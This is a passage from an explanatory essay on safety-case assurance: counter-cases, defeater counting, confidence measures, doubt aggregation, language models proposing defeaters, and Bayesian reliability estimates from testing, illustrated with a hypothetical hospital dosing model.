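A defeater usually challenges one point, whereas a counter-case is a whole structured argument that the main case fails to justify its conclusion. It needn't show that the system is dangerous. In the hospital example, its top claim would be that the main case doesn't establish the limit of one in 100,000. That claim could be true even if the real figure were lower.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2020 that an author could start a counter-case almost mechanically by inverting the original. Defeaters that the team has dealt with become claims, and the team's claims become a source of defeaters. In the hospital, "an outdated kidney test misleads the model and the program together" would become a claim again. The author would then have to rebut the hospital's answer that the program gets its results from the laboratory. She might point out that the laboratory has no recent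 results for patients who arrive from another hospital, and then ask whether staff override the block for them.

A counter-case can also combine doubts that the team considered separately. The team might have dismissed late test results, incomplete notes and rushed discharges as each too rare to matter, although all three are likely to affect the same patients on a busy Friday. However, somebody has to write and maintain this second argument. Bloomfield and Rushby presented counter-cases as a new idea whose usefulness they still had to evaluate.

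### Counting defeaters

Goodenough and his co-authors also proposed a score for confidence in a claim, which they call a Baconian probability. In the keypad example, the team has eliminated four of the six doubts, so its confidence is 4|6, read as "four out of six". A score of 0|6 would mean no confidence, and 6|6 total confidence. The score is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true. Confidence is supposed to rise with the first number, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the size of the increase is undefined.

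Graydon shows that the engineering version of the score drops the ordering it had in philosophy and is only a count. L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who formalised Bacon's method, used similar notation for a rank. A scientist put the tests in order, starting with the factor most likely to prove a theory wrong, and each test included all the earlier ones. A theory that reached the fourth test had therefore survived everything that a theory stopped at the third had survived, and more. Cohen allowed such comparisons only between hypotheses of the same kind.

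In Graydon's example of what goes wrong, test results support the claim that some software meets a safety requirement, and an analyst raises two doubts. Somebody may have tested the wrong version, or random memory errors may have corrupted the test report while its author was typing it. Dismissing either doubt gives a score of 1|2, but nobody should rely on the software while the doubt about the version is open.

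The score also depends on how finely people divide their doubts. Graydon cites an example from *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) in which the same evidence scores 1|2 or 3|4, with one doubt remaining in both cases, depending on whether the analyst counts paths through the program or blocks of code.

Goodenough and his co-authors knew about these problems. They advise readers to ignore the total and look at the remaining doubts, and they expect developers to leave out trivial ones. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently. The score might be useful anyway if most defeaters were about equally important, but in 2016 he knew of no study that had tested this.

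The most serious defect is that the score counts only the doubts that somebody raised. A team that thinks of one easy objection and answers it gets 1|1, which counts as total confidence, while a team that answers forty-five of fifty objections gets a lower score but probably has a much better case. Before the engineer asked about kidney tests, the hospital could have reported that it had resolved every doubt.

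Some later methods give defeaters different weights. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives an example with made-up probabilities in which refuting one defeater raises confidence in a claim by 0.08 and refuting another raises it by 0.03. *Certus* (2025), a language for writing confidence assessments, lets an author express different degrees of confidence in a defeater, and checks that the author's formulas follow twelve rules about how defeaters may affect the result. Both can distinguish serious doubts from trivial ones, but the weights depend on someone's judgement, and a doubt that nobody raised still gets no weight. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) still lists Baconian scores among the standard quantitative methods.

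### When may the search stop?

Anyone can raise another doubt about anything. Goodenough and colleagues report that this disturbs most people when they first learn about eliminative argumentation. They answer that every safety case is open to revision, and that at some point people decide they have dealt with enough doubts and move on. In eliminative argumentation, an author stops refining when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt would be credible, and marks that point in the diagram so that reviewers can disagree with the decision to stop.

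Indefeasibility, the stopping rule in Assurance 2.0, sets a similar standard. Both answers are flawed because they rely on what the searchers find credible. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case could have sincerely said that they had no credible doubts left.

Graydon describes another approach, which he proposed with Hawkins, Kelly and Knight in 2011, of attaching a separate confidence argument to the steps of a safety case. This argument must show that the step is well supported, that the authors have identified its weaknesses, and that the remaining weaknesses are acceptable. To defend the second point, the authors must explain how they searched for weaknesses, which would have been harder for the Nimrod team than declaring itself satisfied.

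A standard list of questions can also give the search a definite end. Cohen expected each science to build up its own list of factors that had overturned theories in the past. Argumentation theorists have written similar lists for common forms of argument, such as six critical questions about an appeal to expert opinion, including how credible the expert is. Assurance 2.0 has only five kinds of block, so somebody could write a list for each. The list for a decomposition could include the question of what is missing, and the list for a calculation could include what the parts have in common. Asking the second question would have led the hospital to the kidney tests. But a list contains only the kinds of mistake that people have made before.

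Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, but they leave the methods to a separate report. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes a series of workshops for finding defeaters, which at least bring in people who didn't write the argument. Their findings are probably better evidence of whether the search is complete than the team's own sense that it is. If three outside pharmacists spend a week on the hospital's case and raise only doubts that are already in the file, the hospital has some reason to stop, but it should keep looking if each of them finds a serious new problem.

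It is harder to know when to stop looking for defeaters with the model than with the program, because only the program has a specification that the hospital can go through line by line, asking how each part could fail. Nobody can list the ways a phrase in a patient's notes might lead the model to the wrong dose.

### Language models that propose defeaters

A language model might help find defeaters if the task takes imagination and a fresh perspective. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) aimed to use OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to generate defeaters for eliminative arguments. Later that year, Gohar and Lutz reported in *CoDefeater* (2024) what they describe as the first empirical results on how well a language model does this.

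The study tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on two assurance cases for which people had already written defeaters. One case, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters, covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters, covered the battery of a small drone. The model received one claim at a time and was told to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the defeaters. It got no examples or information about the system. Two researchers then independently compared its answers with the human defeaters.

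In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed fewer than 15%, 17 in total. When Gohar and Lutz asked for more defeaters in the drone case, it gave five reasonable ones that the human analysts hadn't thought of. One was that the drone might drain its battery avoiding obstacles such as attacking birds, which are a real danger to drones.

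In the 17 misses, the model had trouble with defeaters that question an assumption hidden in the claim. One of the collider claims is that a protective unit reacts to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one nearby might mislead the unit. The model accepted the choice of signal and looked for other problems. The hospital's doubt about kidney tests also questions a hidden assumption, that the latest test in the notes is the latest one done.

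Matching human defeaters is also a limited measure of success, because it rewards a model for finding what people had already found, and partial matches make up a large share of the result. The model also produced redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints, and Gohar and Lutz don't report how many suggestions an analyst would have to read to find a useful one. They call the study preliminary. Models have improved a lot since GPT-3.5, so its misses don't show what a current model would overlook.

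Once a model can produce defeaters in seconds, keeping track of them becomes a bigger part of the job. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defeater Cards* that research on defeaters, including the work with language models, has concentrated on finding them while a team is first writing its case, with much less on what happens to them in later audits and maintenance. After reviewing 46 papers, they drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and designed a card to record the information. The card includes who or what raised the doubt and with what expertise, which version of the system it applies to, why the team took it seriously or dismissed it, and what should prompt another look. They have tried the cards on two case studies and leave user studies for future work.

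Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records let teams game an audit and project false confidence. Language models could make this easier. A team could generate a hundred weak doubts in an afternoon, answer ninety-eight of them, and report a score of 98|100. The score alone would impress a reviewer, who would need the cards to see what the two open doubts were and how little the other ninety-eight had mattered.

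## How is confidence in a finished case assessed?

The hospital's team has answered its defeaters and changed the program, and someone now has to decide whether to switch the system on. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2022 that confidence in a case "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement". They now ask assessors to look at a case from four perspectives: logical soundness, probabilistic assessment, dialectical examination (challenging the case with defeaters) and residual doubts.

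### Why logic comes first

Assessors first check that the argument is indefeasibly sound. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as the most important test because strength in one part of a case can't make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent evidence about the dosing table doesn't help if a doctor can print the model's draft before the program checks it, and a single score that combined the two would hide the gap.

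The drawback is that soundness has no degrees. An assessor either accepts a claim or doesn't, and the argument looks the same whether the evidence just passed the threshold or far exceeded it. The assessor therefore needs a way to weigh evidence before accepting it.

### How strongly does the evidence support the claim?

The obvious measure is the probability that the claim C is true given the evidence E, written P(C|E) and called the posterior. It can mislead, because the posterior may be high only because everyone believed the claim already. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which isolate what the evidence contributed. They attribute one to Keynes:

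Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

This compares belief in the claim after seeing the evidence with belief before it, which is called the prior. The other comes from the wartime code-breaking of Good and Turing:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

Good's measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Both measures are positive when the evidence supports the claim, zero when it is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim.

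Suppose the hospital sends an inspector to look for any way round the program, and the inspector reports finding none (E). In this invented example, if there is no way round (C), the inspector reports this 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If there is one, the inspector misses it 30% of the time. Before the inspection, the team thought the two possibilities equally likely. So P(E|C) is 0.9, P(E|not C) is 0.3 and the prior P(C) is 0.5.

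The ratio in Good's measure is 0.9/0.3, or 3. The probability that the inspector reports finding nothing is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The claim is true in 0.45 of that 0.6, so the posterior is 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. The ratio in Keynes' measure is 0.75/0.5, or 1.5.

The same inspection leads to very different posteriors if the team starts with a different opinion (logarithms are to base 10):

| Prior | Posterior | Keynes | Good |
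|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Reporting only the 0.96 would make a mediocre inspection look impressive. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a similar example with made-up numbers. After some software passes its tests, the probability that it is correct is 99.49%. But incorrect software would also have passed 33% of the time, because the method for judging test results is unreliable, so the ratio in Good's measure is again only about 3. The posterior is high because the example assumes the software was 98.5% likely to be correct before testing.

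Good's measure also helps in deciding where to spend money. A 75% chance that nothing gets round the program is far too low for the hospital. Eliminating the inspector's false alarms would raise it only to 77%, whereas cutting the missed routes from 30% to 3% would raise it to 97%. A second inspection with the same error rates would raise it to 90% if the two inspectors' mistakes were unrelated. If the second inspector used the same checklist and was bound to miss whatever the first had missed, the figure would stay at 75%. Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule that the best additional evidence is surprising given only the existing evidence but unsurprising if the claim is true. After many successful tests, another success would not be surprising, so they recommend a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code.

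Assessors needn't supply precise probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale with representative values: certain (1), very confident (0.99), confident (0.9), neutral (0.5), surprised (0.1) and very surprised (0.01). On Keynes' measure, an expert who moves from neutral to confident scores 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". That description is misleading, because the highest possible score from neutral is 0.30. Moving from neutral to very confident scores 0.30 after rounding, so Keynes' measure hardly distinguishes 90% from 99%, a difference that matters a great deal for safety. On Good's measure, the two moves score 0.95 and 2.0.

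Strong confirmation of a claim isn't enough to justify using it in a deductive argument. Learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from one in 52 to one in four. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is still one half, because learning that it is an ace gives no information about its suit. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that when a claim has several parts, the evidence must support every part.

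People may also be bad at this sort of estimate. In one experiment, subjects read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a newer interpretation, in which the subjects were judging how well the description supported each statement. If so, confirmation measures suit the way people think. But people asked for a probability may then give a judgement of support instead, which would be a problem for the next stage of the assessment.

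### How doubt accumulates

Probabilistic assessment starts with an estimate of confidence in each claim at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. This confidence is separate from any probability stated in a claim. For example, the hospital's top claim includes a limit of one dose in 100,000, and an assessor might be 90% confident that the limit holds.

Doubt is one minus confidence, so an assessor who is 99% confident in a claim has 1% doubt. If a deductive step needs all of its subclaims, then:

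doubt in the parent claim ≤ sum of the doubts in the subclaims

The parent claim can be false only if at least one subclaim is false. In the worst case, the subclaims fail in entirely different circumstances, and the doubt in the parent is the sum of their doubts. This rule does not assume that the subclaims are independent. If they are, multiplying their confidences gives a higher confidence in the parent.

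| Claims needed | Confidence in each | Guaranteed confidence in the parent | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | about 90% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | about 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | about 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | about 90% |

Even 95% confidence in each of twenty claims guarantees no minimum confidence in the parent claim they support. The parent may still be likely. If the twenty claims would all fail in the same circumstances, for example, confidence in the parent would be 95%. The assessor can't tell how much confidence the parent deserves without knowing how the doubts about the twenty claims are related.

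To guarantee 95% confidence in a case that depends on a hundred claims, the author must be 99.95% confident in each claim on average. Few people can honestly say they have that much confidence in a review or an expert's opinion. The author can instead depend on fewer claims, or understand how the doubts about them are related well enough to justify higher confidence than the guaranteed minimum.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both adding doubts and multiplying confidences, but in August 2025 they withdrew that advice for general use. Both calculations give very low confidence figures at the top of a large case and take almost no account of how the argument is organised. Perversely, deleting a branch of the argument, along with its evidence, raises the calculated confidence. Adding doubts still gives a correct bound when all the claims are needed, but Bloomfield and Rushby no longer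 treat that bound as a good general estimate.

### The same numbers, from 55% to 99.7%

Their replacement starts from the situations in which the parent claim would be false. Each subclaim eliminates some of them, and confidence in the parent depends on how much the eliminated situations overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the various formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

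| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on those before it | Multiply 90% by 89% and 95%, the later figures assuming that the earlier subclaims are true | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
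| One covers everything the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
| Independent ways of supporting the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of row matters far more than a few percentage points in any estimate, and the most attractive row also needs the strongest assumption. In another of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. But the assessors are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are different enough. Multiplying by this gives just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

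Another problem is that the weighted average can be higher than the probability that all the subclaims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system facing two hazards, with 60% of the risk from one alone, 30% from the other alone and 10% from everything else, including both together. Confidence that the system copes is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, and the weighted average is 90.5%. If the weights are how often each situation arises, 90.5% is a reasonable figure for the probability that the system copes on one occasion. But if the parent claim is that the system copes with all three situations, its probability can't be higher than 80%, the lowest of the three. The logical assessment treats every subclaim as necessary, so an assessor has to be clear about which of these two claims the percentage describes.

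Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula that connects confidence in a case to the risk from the system, citing a 2018 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency:

overall risk = P × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if the case is wrong)

P is confidence in the case. Suppose the risk is one dangerous dose in 100,000 if the hospital's case is right, but might be one in 1,000 if it is wrong. With 90% confidence in the case, the overall risk is about 11 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the case is wrong. With 99% confidence, it is about two in 100,000. The claimed limit therefore means little unless the hospital also states its confidence in the case. Engineers can use the same confidence as a starting point when they draw conclusions from failure-free tests.

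*CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides by Rushby, restricts these figures to tracking the weak and strong parts of an argument, comparing arguments made with different amounts of effort, and assessing residual risks. None of them is meant to be used to decide whether to deploy a system. Bloomfield and Rushby called their methods of probabilistic assessment "fairly weak" in 2024. Despite the new formulas, the latest revision of their report (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) still makes indefeasible logic and dialectical examination the primary criteria.

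### Challenging the finished case

Developers do most of the dialectical examination while they write the case, but assessors can add their own defeaters at the end. The assessors review the case without rebuilding it, though they may commission independent analyses that produce new evidence. They may also write a "sentencing statement" to justify the deployment decision.

Confirmation measures also belong partly to this perspective. To estimate P(E|not C), the hospital's assessors have to suppose there is a way round the program and ask how the inspector would have missed it, a question that someone who has spent months arguing that there is no way round may never have considered.

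In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby put this examination before the probabilities, so assessors calculate confidence only for an argument that has survived its challenges. They may still return to the examination after the calculation. Suppose the hospital's claim about the dosing table just passes the threshold for acceptance, while the claims around it pass easily. All of them count as true in the logical assessment, but the assessors can see from the estimates that the dosing claim is weaker and attach a defeater to it.

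### How large a doubt can a team accept?

Some doubts remain after all this. For example, a system that can withstand the failure of one sensor may lose two, and a human reviewer may overlook a mistake. For each residual doubt, the team considers how likely the doubt is to be justified and the worst that could happen if it is. The risk combines the two and must be below a threshold.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort the risks into four classes:

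- **Significant:** one such doubt exceeds the threshold, so the team must treat it as a defeater and remove or reduce the problem.
- **Minor:** one is acceptable, but many together might not be.
- **Manageable:** a group of minor risks whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** even many of the same kind don't matter.

The only risks allowed in a finished case are negligible ones and minor ones that are manageable as a group. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings from a code-analysis program that can't determine whether there is an error, so a person has to check. They write that ten of these might be acceptable, but not a hundred. Warnings about code style might be negligible however many there are.

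The hospital could estimate the size of its doubts in the same way. Suppose it works out that the slight inaccuracy of its kidney tests causes at most one dangerous dose in ten million. The hospital claims a rate of no more than one in 100,000, so this doubt uses up 1% of the allowance. A hundred such doubts would use all of it, leaving no room for the errors the hospital already knew about. A team that approves doubts one at a time can easily miss this, because each decision is reasonable by itself.

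The classification doesn't determine where a team should set the threshold, and the team can still underestimate the worst consequences. But these rules would have required somebody to put each of the Nimrod's open risks in a class and give reasons. Even if the same people had called the fuel pipe negligible, a later reader could have found the entry and disputed it.

### Matching effort to risk

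Assurance is expensive, and a fault in a cabin light matters less than one in the flight controls. DO-178C, the guidance for software in commercial aircraft, therefore sets several levels, with A the most critical. Rushby counts the objectives that developers must meet at each:

| Level | Objectives | Of which needing independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

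Software at Levels A to C must have both high-level and low-level requirements. Level D software needs only the high-level ones, so the argument has to go from what the software should do to the finished program in one larger step instead of two.

Rushby reasoned that if a Level A case is compelling, the cases for lower levels must be less so, and that someone ought to know how much less. Assurance 2.0 requires a sound argument at every level but allows a lower threshold for the evidence. For a less critical system, the developers might test that the program takes each branch in its code but skip the more demanding tests of what determines which branch it takes. The argument would still be sound, but people would have less confidence in its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers are most useful here, for comparing how much confidence different amounts of work would provide.

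Bloomfield and Rushby's old formulas were badly suited to this purpose because they gave a higher score to a case with a branch missing. The new ones at least take into account what each piece of evidence contributes. Bloomfield and Rushby haven't yet compared them with the informal ways engineers already make these trade-offs, although they say the comparison would be interesting.

### The case against putting numbers on confidence

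Graydon, who criticised the practice of counting defeaters, also examined methods that use probabilities or similar scores. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, altered the examples that the inventors of twelve such methods had published. They found that every method could produce an implausible result. Bloomfield and Rushby reply to each of the main types of counterexample in their 2025 report.

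One type of problem arises when a claim has, say, twenty subclaims, nineteen with high confidence and one with very low confidence. Many methods still assign high confidence to the parent claim, so a reader who looks only at the top claim would accept the argument despite the weak subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that in Assurance 2.0 nobody would have accepted that subclaim as true, so the assessment would have stopped before anyone calculated confidence.

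This works when the subclaim is obviously bad, but less well when it is only doubtful. Suppose an assessor accepts one subclaim with 70% confidence and nineteen others with 99%. The plain average is still nearly 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that probabilities help to find such weak claims, which is true if the assessor looks through the whole tree, but the assessor can't find them from the top figure alone.

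In another counterexample, dividing a claim more finely raises the average confidence. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived. They say arguments usually divide naturally, and each tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. A simpler answer is to weight the subclaims. If the ten pieces share the weight of the original subclaim, the average stays at 72.5%. But someone has to choose the weights, and an author who wants a high score has a reason to give more weight to the stronger subclaims.

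In the most striking counterexample, a system is safe if its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. One method gave about 89.5% confidence in safety when confidence that the list was complete was 85%. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list's completeness to 0.01%, the method still gave 86.4% confidence in safety. Assurance 2.0 treats the list's completeness as a side-claim, which nobody would accept at 0.01% confidence. If someone calculated the result anyway, multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim would give 0.009%. This is a good reply to the counterexample and supports the practice of writing side-claims down.

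Bloomfield and Rushby think the general problem with the twelve methods is that they combined two tasks, checking whether an argument holds together and measuring its strength. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. As an example of misleading numbers, they cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical estimates of risk while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

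Their replies address the counterexamples better than they address Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. Inventors usually offered an example with a plausible-looking answer, without a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. The 2025 report also relies on worked examples, and Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities in one of them were "plucked from the air". Handling known counterexamples counts in a method's favor, but it doesn't show that the method leads to better decisions.

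### What practitioners do, and whether it works

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had contributed to real assurance cases and coded the transcripts by theme. The most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. Participants preferred qualitative methods. They worried that quantitative ones would produce untrustworthy results, and doubted that a subtle judgement could be "reduced to a number". They said the obstacles to using formal methods of any kind included extra work, poor guidance and difficulty interpreting the results.

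The nineteen interviews suggest that experienced people already put reasoning and defeaters ahead of probabilities, much as Bloomfield and Rushby do, though so few interviews can't establish how common each practice is across industries. This similarity makes Assurance 2.0 easier to adopt, but it doesn't show that the method works. The study recorded what practitioners do and think, and didn't test whether those who search for defeaters approve fewer unsafe systems than those who use a checklist.

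Bloomfield and Rushby mention several other surveys, interviews and experiments, which they say explore users' opinions and experiences. They offer no measurements showing that confirmation measures, the four classes of residual risk or the new formulas improve decisions. The good safety record of commercial aircraft isn't evidence that they do, because regulators certified those aircraft under guidance such as DO-178C.

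Researchers could test review methods directly by planting known flaws in a set of assurance cases, giving the cases to reviewers who use different methods, and counting how many flaws each group finds and how many sound cases it wrongly rejects. From these counts they could estimate P(E|C) and P(E|not C), where E is a reviewer's approval and C is the claim that the case is sound.

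## How much confidence can testing give?

The hospital's model drafted 20 bad doses for 5,000 past patients. If those patients are a fair sample of future ones, we can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below about 0.6%, so the test easily supports the claim of at most one bad draft in 100. The hospital's main claim is much harder to test, because it allows only one dose in 100,000 to be out of range and still reach a patient's list. To support that claim with 95% confidence by testing the whole system, pharmacists would have to check about 300,000 doses on the lists and find none out of range. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time. At a minute per dose, one pharmacist would need 5,000 hours to check them all.

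### What a clean record predicts

Suppose a system fails on each demand with the same unknown probability q, whatever happened on earlier demands. An assessor who knows nothing about q might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given q, the probability of n demands without a failure is (1 − q)^n, and the average of this over all values of q is 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the probability of n + m demands without a failure is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that a system with n clean demands behind it will get through the next m:

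P(no failure in the next m, given n without failure) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 100 clean demands, the chance of another 100 is 101/201, or about one half. The chance of another 1,000 is only 9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same rule to hours of running, citing Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner to be so unlikely that none is expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type, which is roughly one failure in a billion hours. Engineers would have to run the system for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, without a failure before they could expect even a 50% chance of it getting through the next billion. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Butler and Finelli also concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability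 of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest rough failure rates for four levels of assurance. If the rates are per hour, the rule gives these test times for one copy of the system:

| Assurance | Failure rate | Failure-free running needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | about six weeks |
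| Modest | 1 in a million | over a century |
| Strong | 1 in a billion | about 115,000 years |
| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | about 115 million years |

They would ask for strong assurance against fatal accidents in aircraft and cars, and perhaps exceptional assurance against AI that threatens human existence. They call these allocations speculative because the right figure depends on how many systems are in use and how much harm each could do.

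A uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the untested system fails on more than half of its demands, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Nobody would install a system with those odds in an aircraft. Engineers usually know a good deal about a system before they test it, and the calculation should use that knowledge.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Aircraft software may have no faults at all of the kind that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that, after studying the design and the checks on it, an assessor gives this a probability of t. With probability 1 − t the software does have such a fault, and then it fails on each demand with probability q. Fault-free software passes every test, so:

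P(no failure in the next m, given n without failure) = [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)^n]

The assessor has an opinion about t but no good way to estimate q. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, avoid the problem by choosing the q that gives the lowest answer. They prove that no prior with the same t, however complicated, gives a lower one. This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

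The worst q is an intermediate value, at which faulty software is likely to pass the tests and fail later. If faulty software failed on every demand, a single passed test would prove that this software was fault-free. If q were tiny, the software would probably get through the future demands even if it were faulty. For t = 0.95 and a future ten times as long as the test, the worst q is about one failure in 4n demands. Faulty software with this q has a 78% chance of passing the test but only a 9% chance of then lasting ten times as long. With these figures, the formula gives 0.964, so the chance of surviving ten times the tested period is at least 96%.

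The same calculation for other values of t gives:

| Prior probability of no faults (t) | Next n demands | Next 10n demands | However many demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% | 95% |

With t = 0 there is no guarantee, because q could be almost 1 and the system could have passed its tests by luck. With t = 95%, the assessor was already 95% sure before testing that the software would never fail. Testing raised confidence that it would survive the next 10n demands by little more than one percentage point, so nearly all the long-term confidence comes from understanding the design.

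Testing adds much more to confidence about the near future. Before any tests, the assessor in the last row must allow for a 5% chance that the software fails in its first hour. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next hour is at most about two in a million. Testing can also give enough confidence in some systems that rarely have to act. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a protection system that will face 100 demands in its lifetime. With t = 90% and 1,000 tests without a failure, the formula puts the chance that the system never fails above 99%.

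*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends these worst-case results to wider sets of possible priors. But somebody still has to justify the prior. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest pointing to a series of similar products from the same organisation that turned out to be fault-free, or to checks known to catch nearly all faults. They admit that nobody can be certain a past product was fault-free, only that it ran for a long time without trouble. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed asking aircraft certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of a particular kind of mistake. They thought the theory explained why aircraft certification works, but the paper only proposes experiments to test this.

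Such judgements can be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments*, cite the failed assessments of the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. In an earlier paper, they mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose original control software was certain to destroy it.

It is hard to see how a developer could claim a useful probability that a language model is free of faults. If the developer knows that the model sometimes gives harmful answers, that probability is zero. The developer could instead make the weaker claim that the model is probably very reliable. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) makes this kind of claim for self-driving cars, which also depend on machine learning. In its example, someone is 80% confident that the cars cause at most one accident in 100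 million kilometres. Over the first million kilometres, cars that reliable are nearly as good as cars with no faults, because even at that rate there would be only a 1% chance of an accident.

But the 80% prior needs evidence to support it. For cars, Bishop and colleagues list simulations, tests on closed circuits, checks on the safety monitors and comparisons with similar systems. For a language model, much of the equivalent evidence would be more tests. A developer who uses those tests to justify the prior can't count them again towards the clean record, and they have the same limits as any other tests.

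Even strong prior confidence that a system is safe may not reduce the testing required enough to make it practical. According to Bishop and colleagues, it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe as the average American driver. Someone who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the average driver would still need 69 million miles.

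### Bootstrapping from early use

When a new type of aircraft enters service, it needs only enough evidence to support its first period of flying, not its whole lifetime. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the few aircraft in service in the first year fly 100,000 hours between them. With 95% prior confidence, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to support that year. If the year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours then support about a million more, and so on, in a process they call bootstrapping.

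How long an accident-free record can justify confidence in a fleet depends on how fast the fleet grows. Bishop and colleagues start with a prior of 92% and require 95% confidence that no accident will happen. A year without accidents then justifies that confidence for five more years if the number of vehicles stays the same, but for only about a year and a half if a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate. After five years of steady production, the evidence would cover the next 7.2 years, or 5.8 if a second identical factory opened. A company that releases a new language model to all its customers on the same day has no early period with few users in which to gather such evidence.

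Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it where there is justified confidence beforehand. The formula is consistent with his objection, since when t = 0 a year without failures guarantees nothing about the next. Early users also face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but consider it ethical, because the risk is tolerable from the start and then falls. Their answer is reasonable if the prior is right, but an overly optimistic prior would expose the first users to more risk than expected, along with other people on the road who never agreed to take part.

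The method also assumes nothing goes wrong. When an incident occurs in aviation, operators report it promptly, investigators look for the cause, and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

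### Who will use the system, and how?

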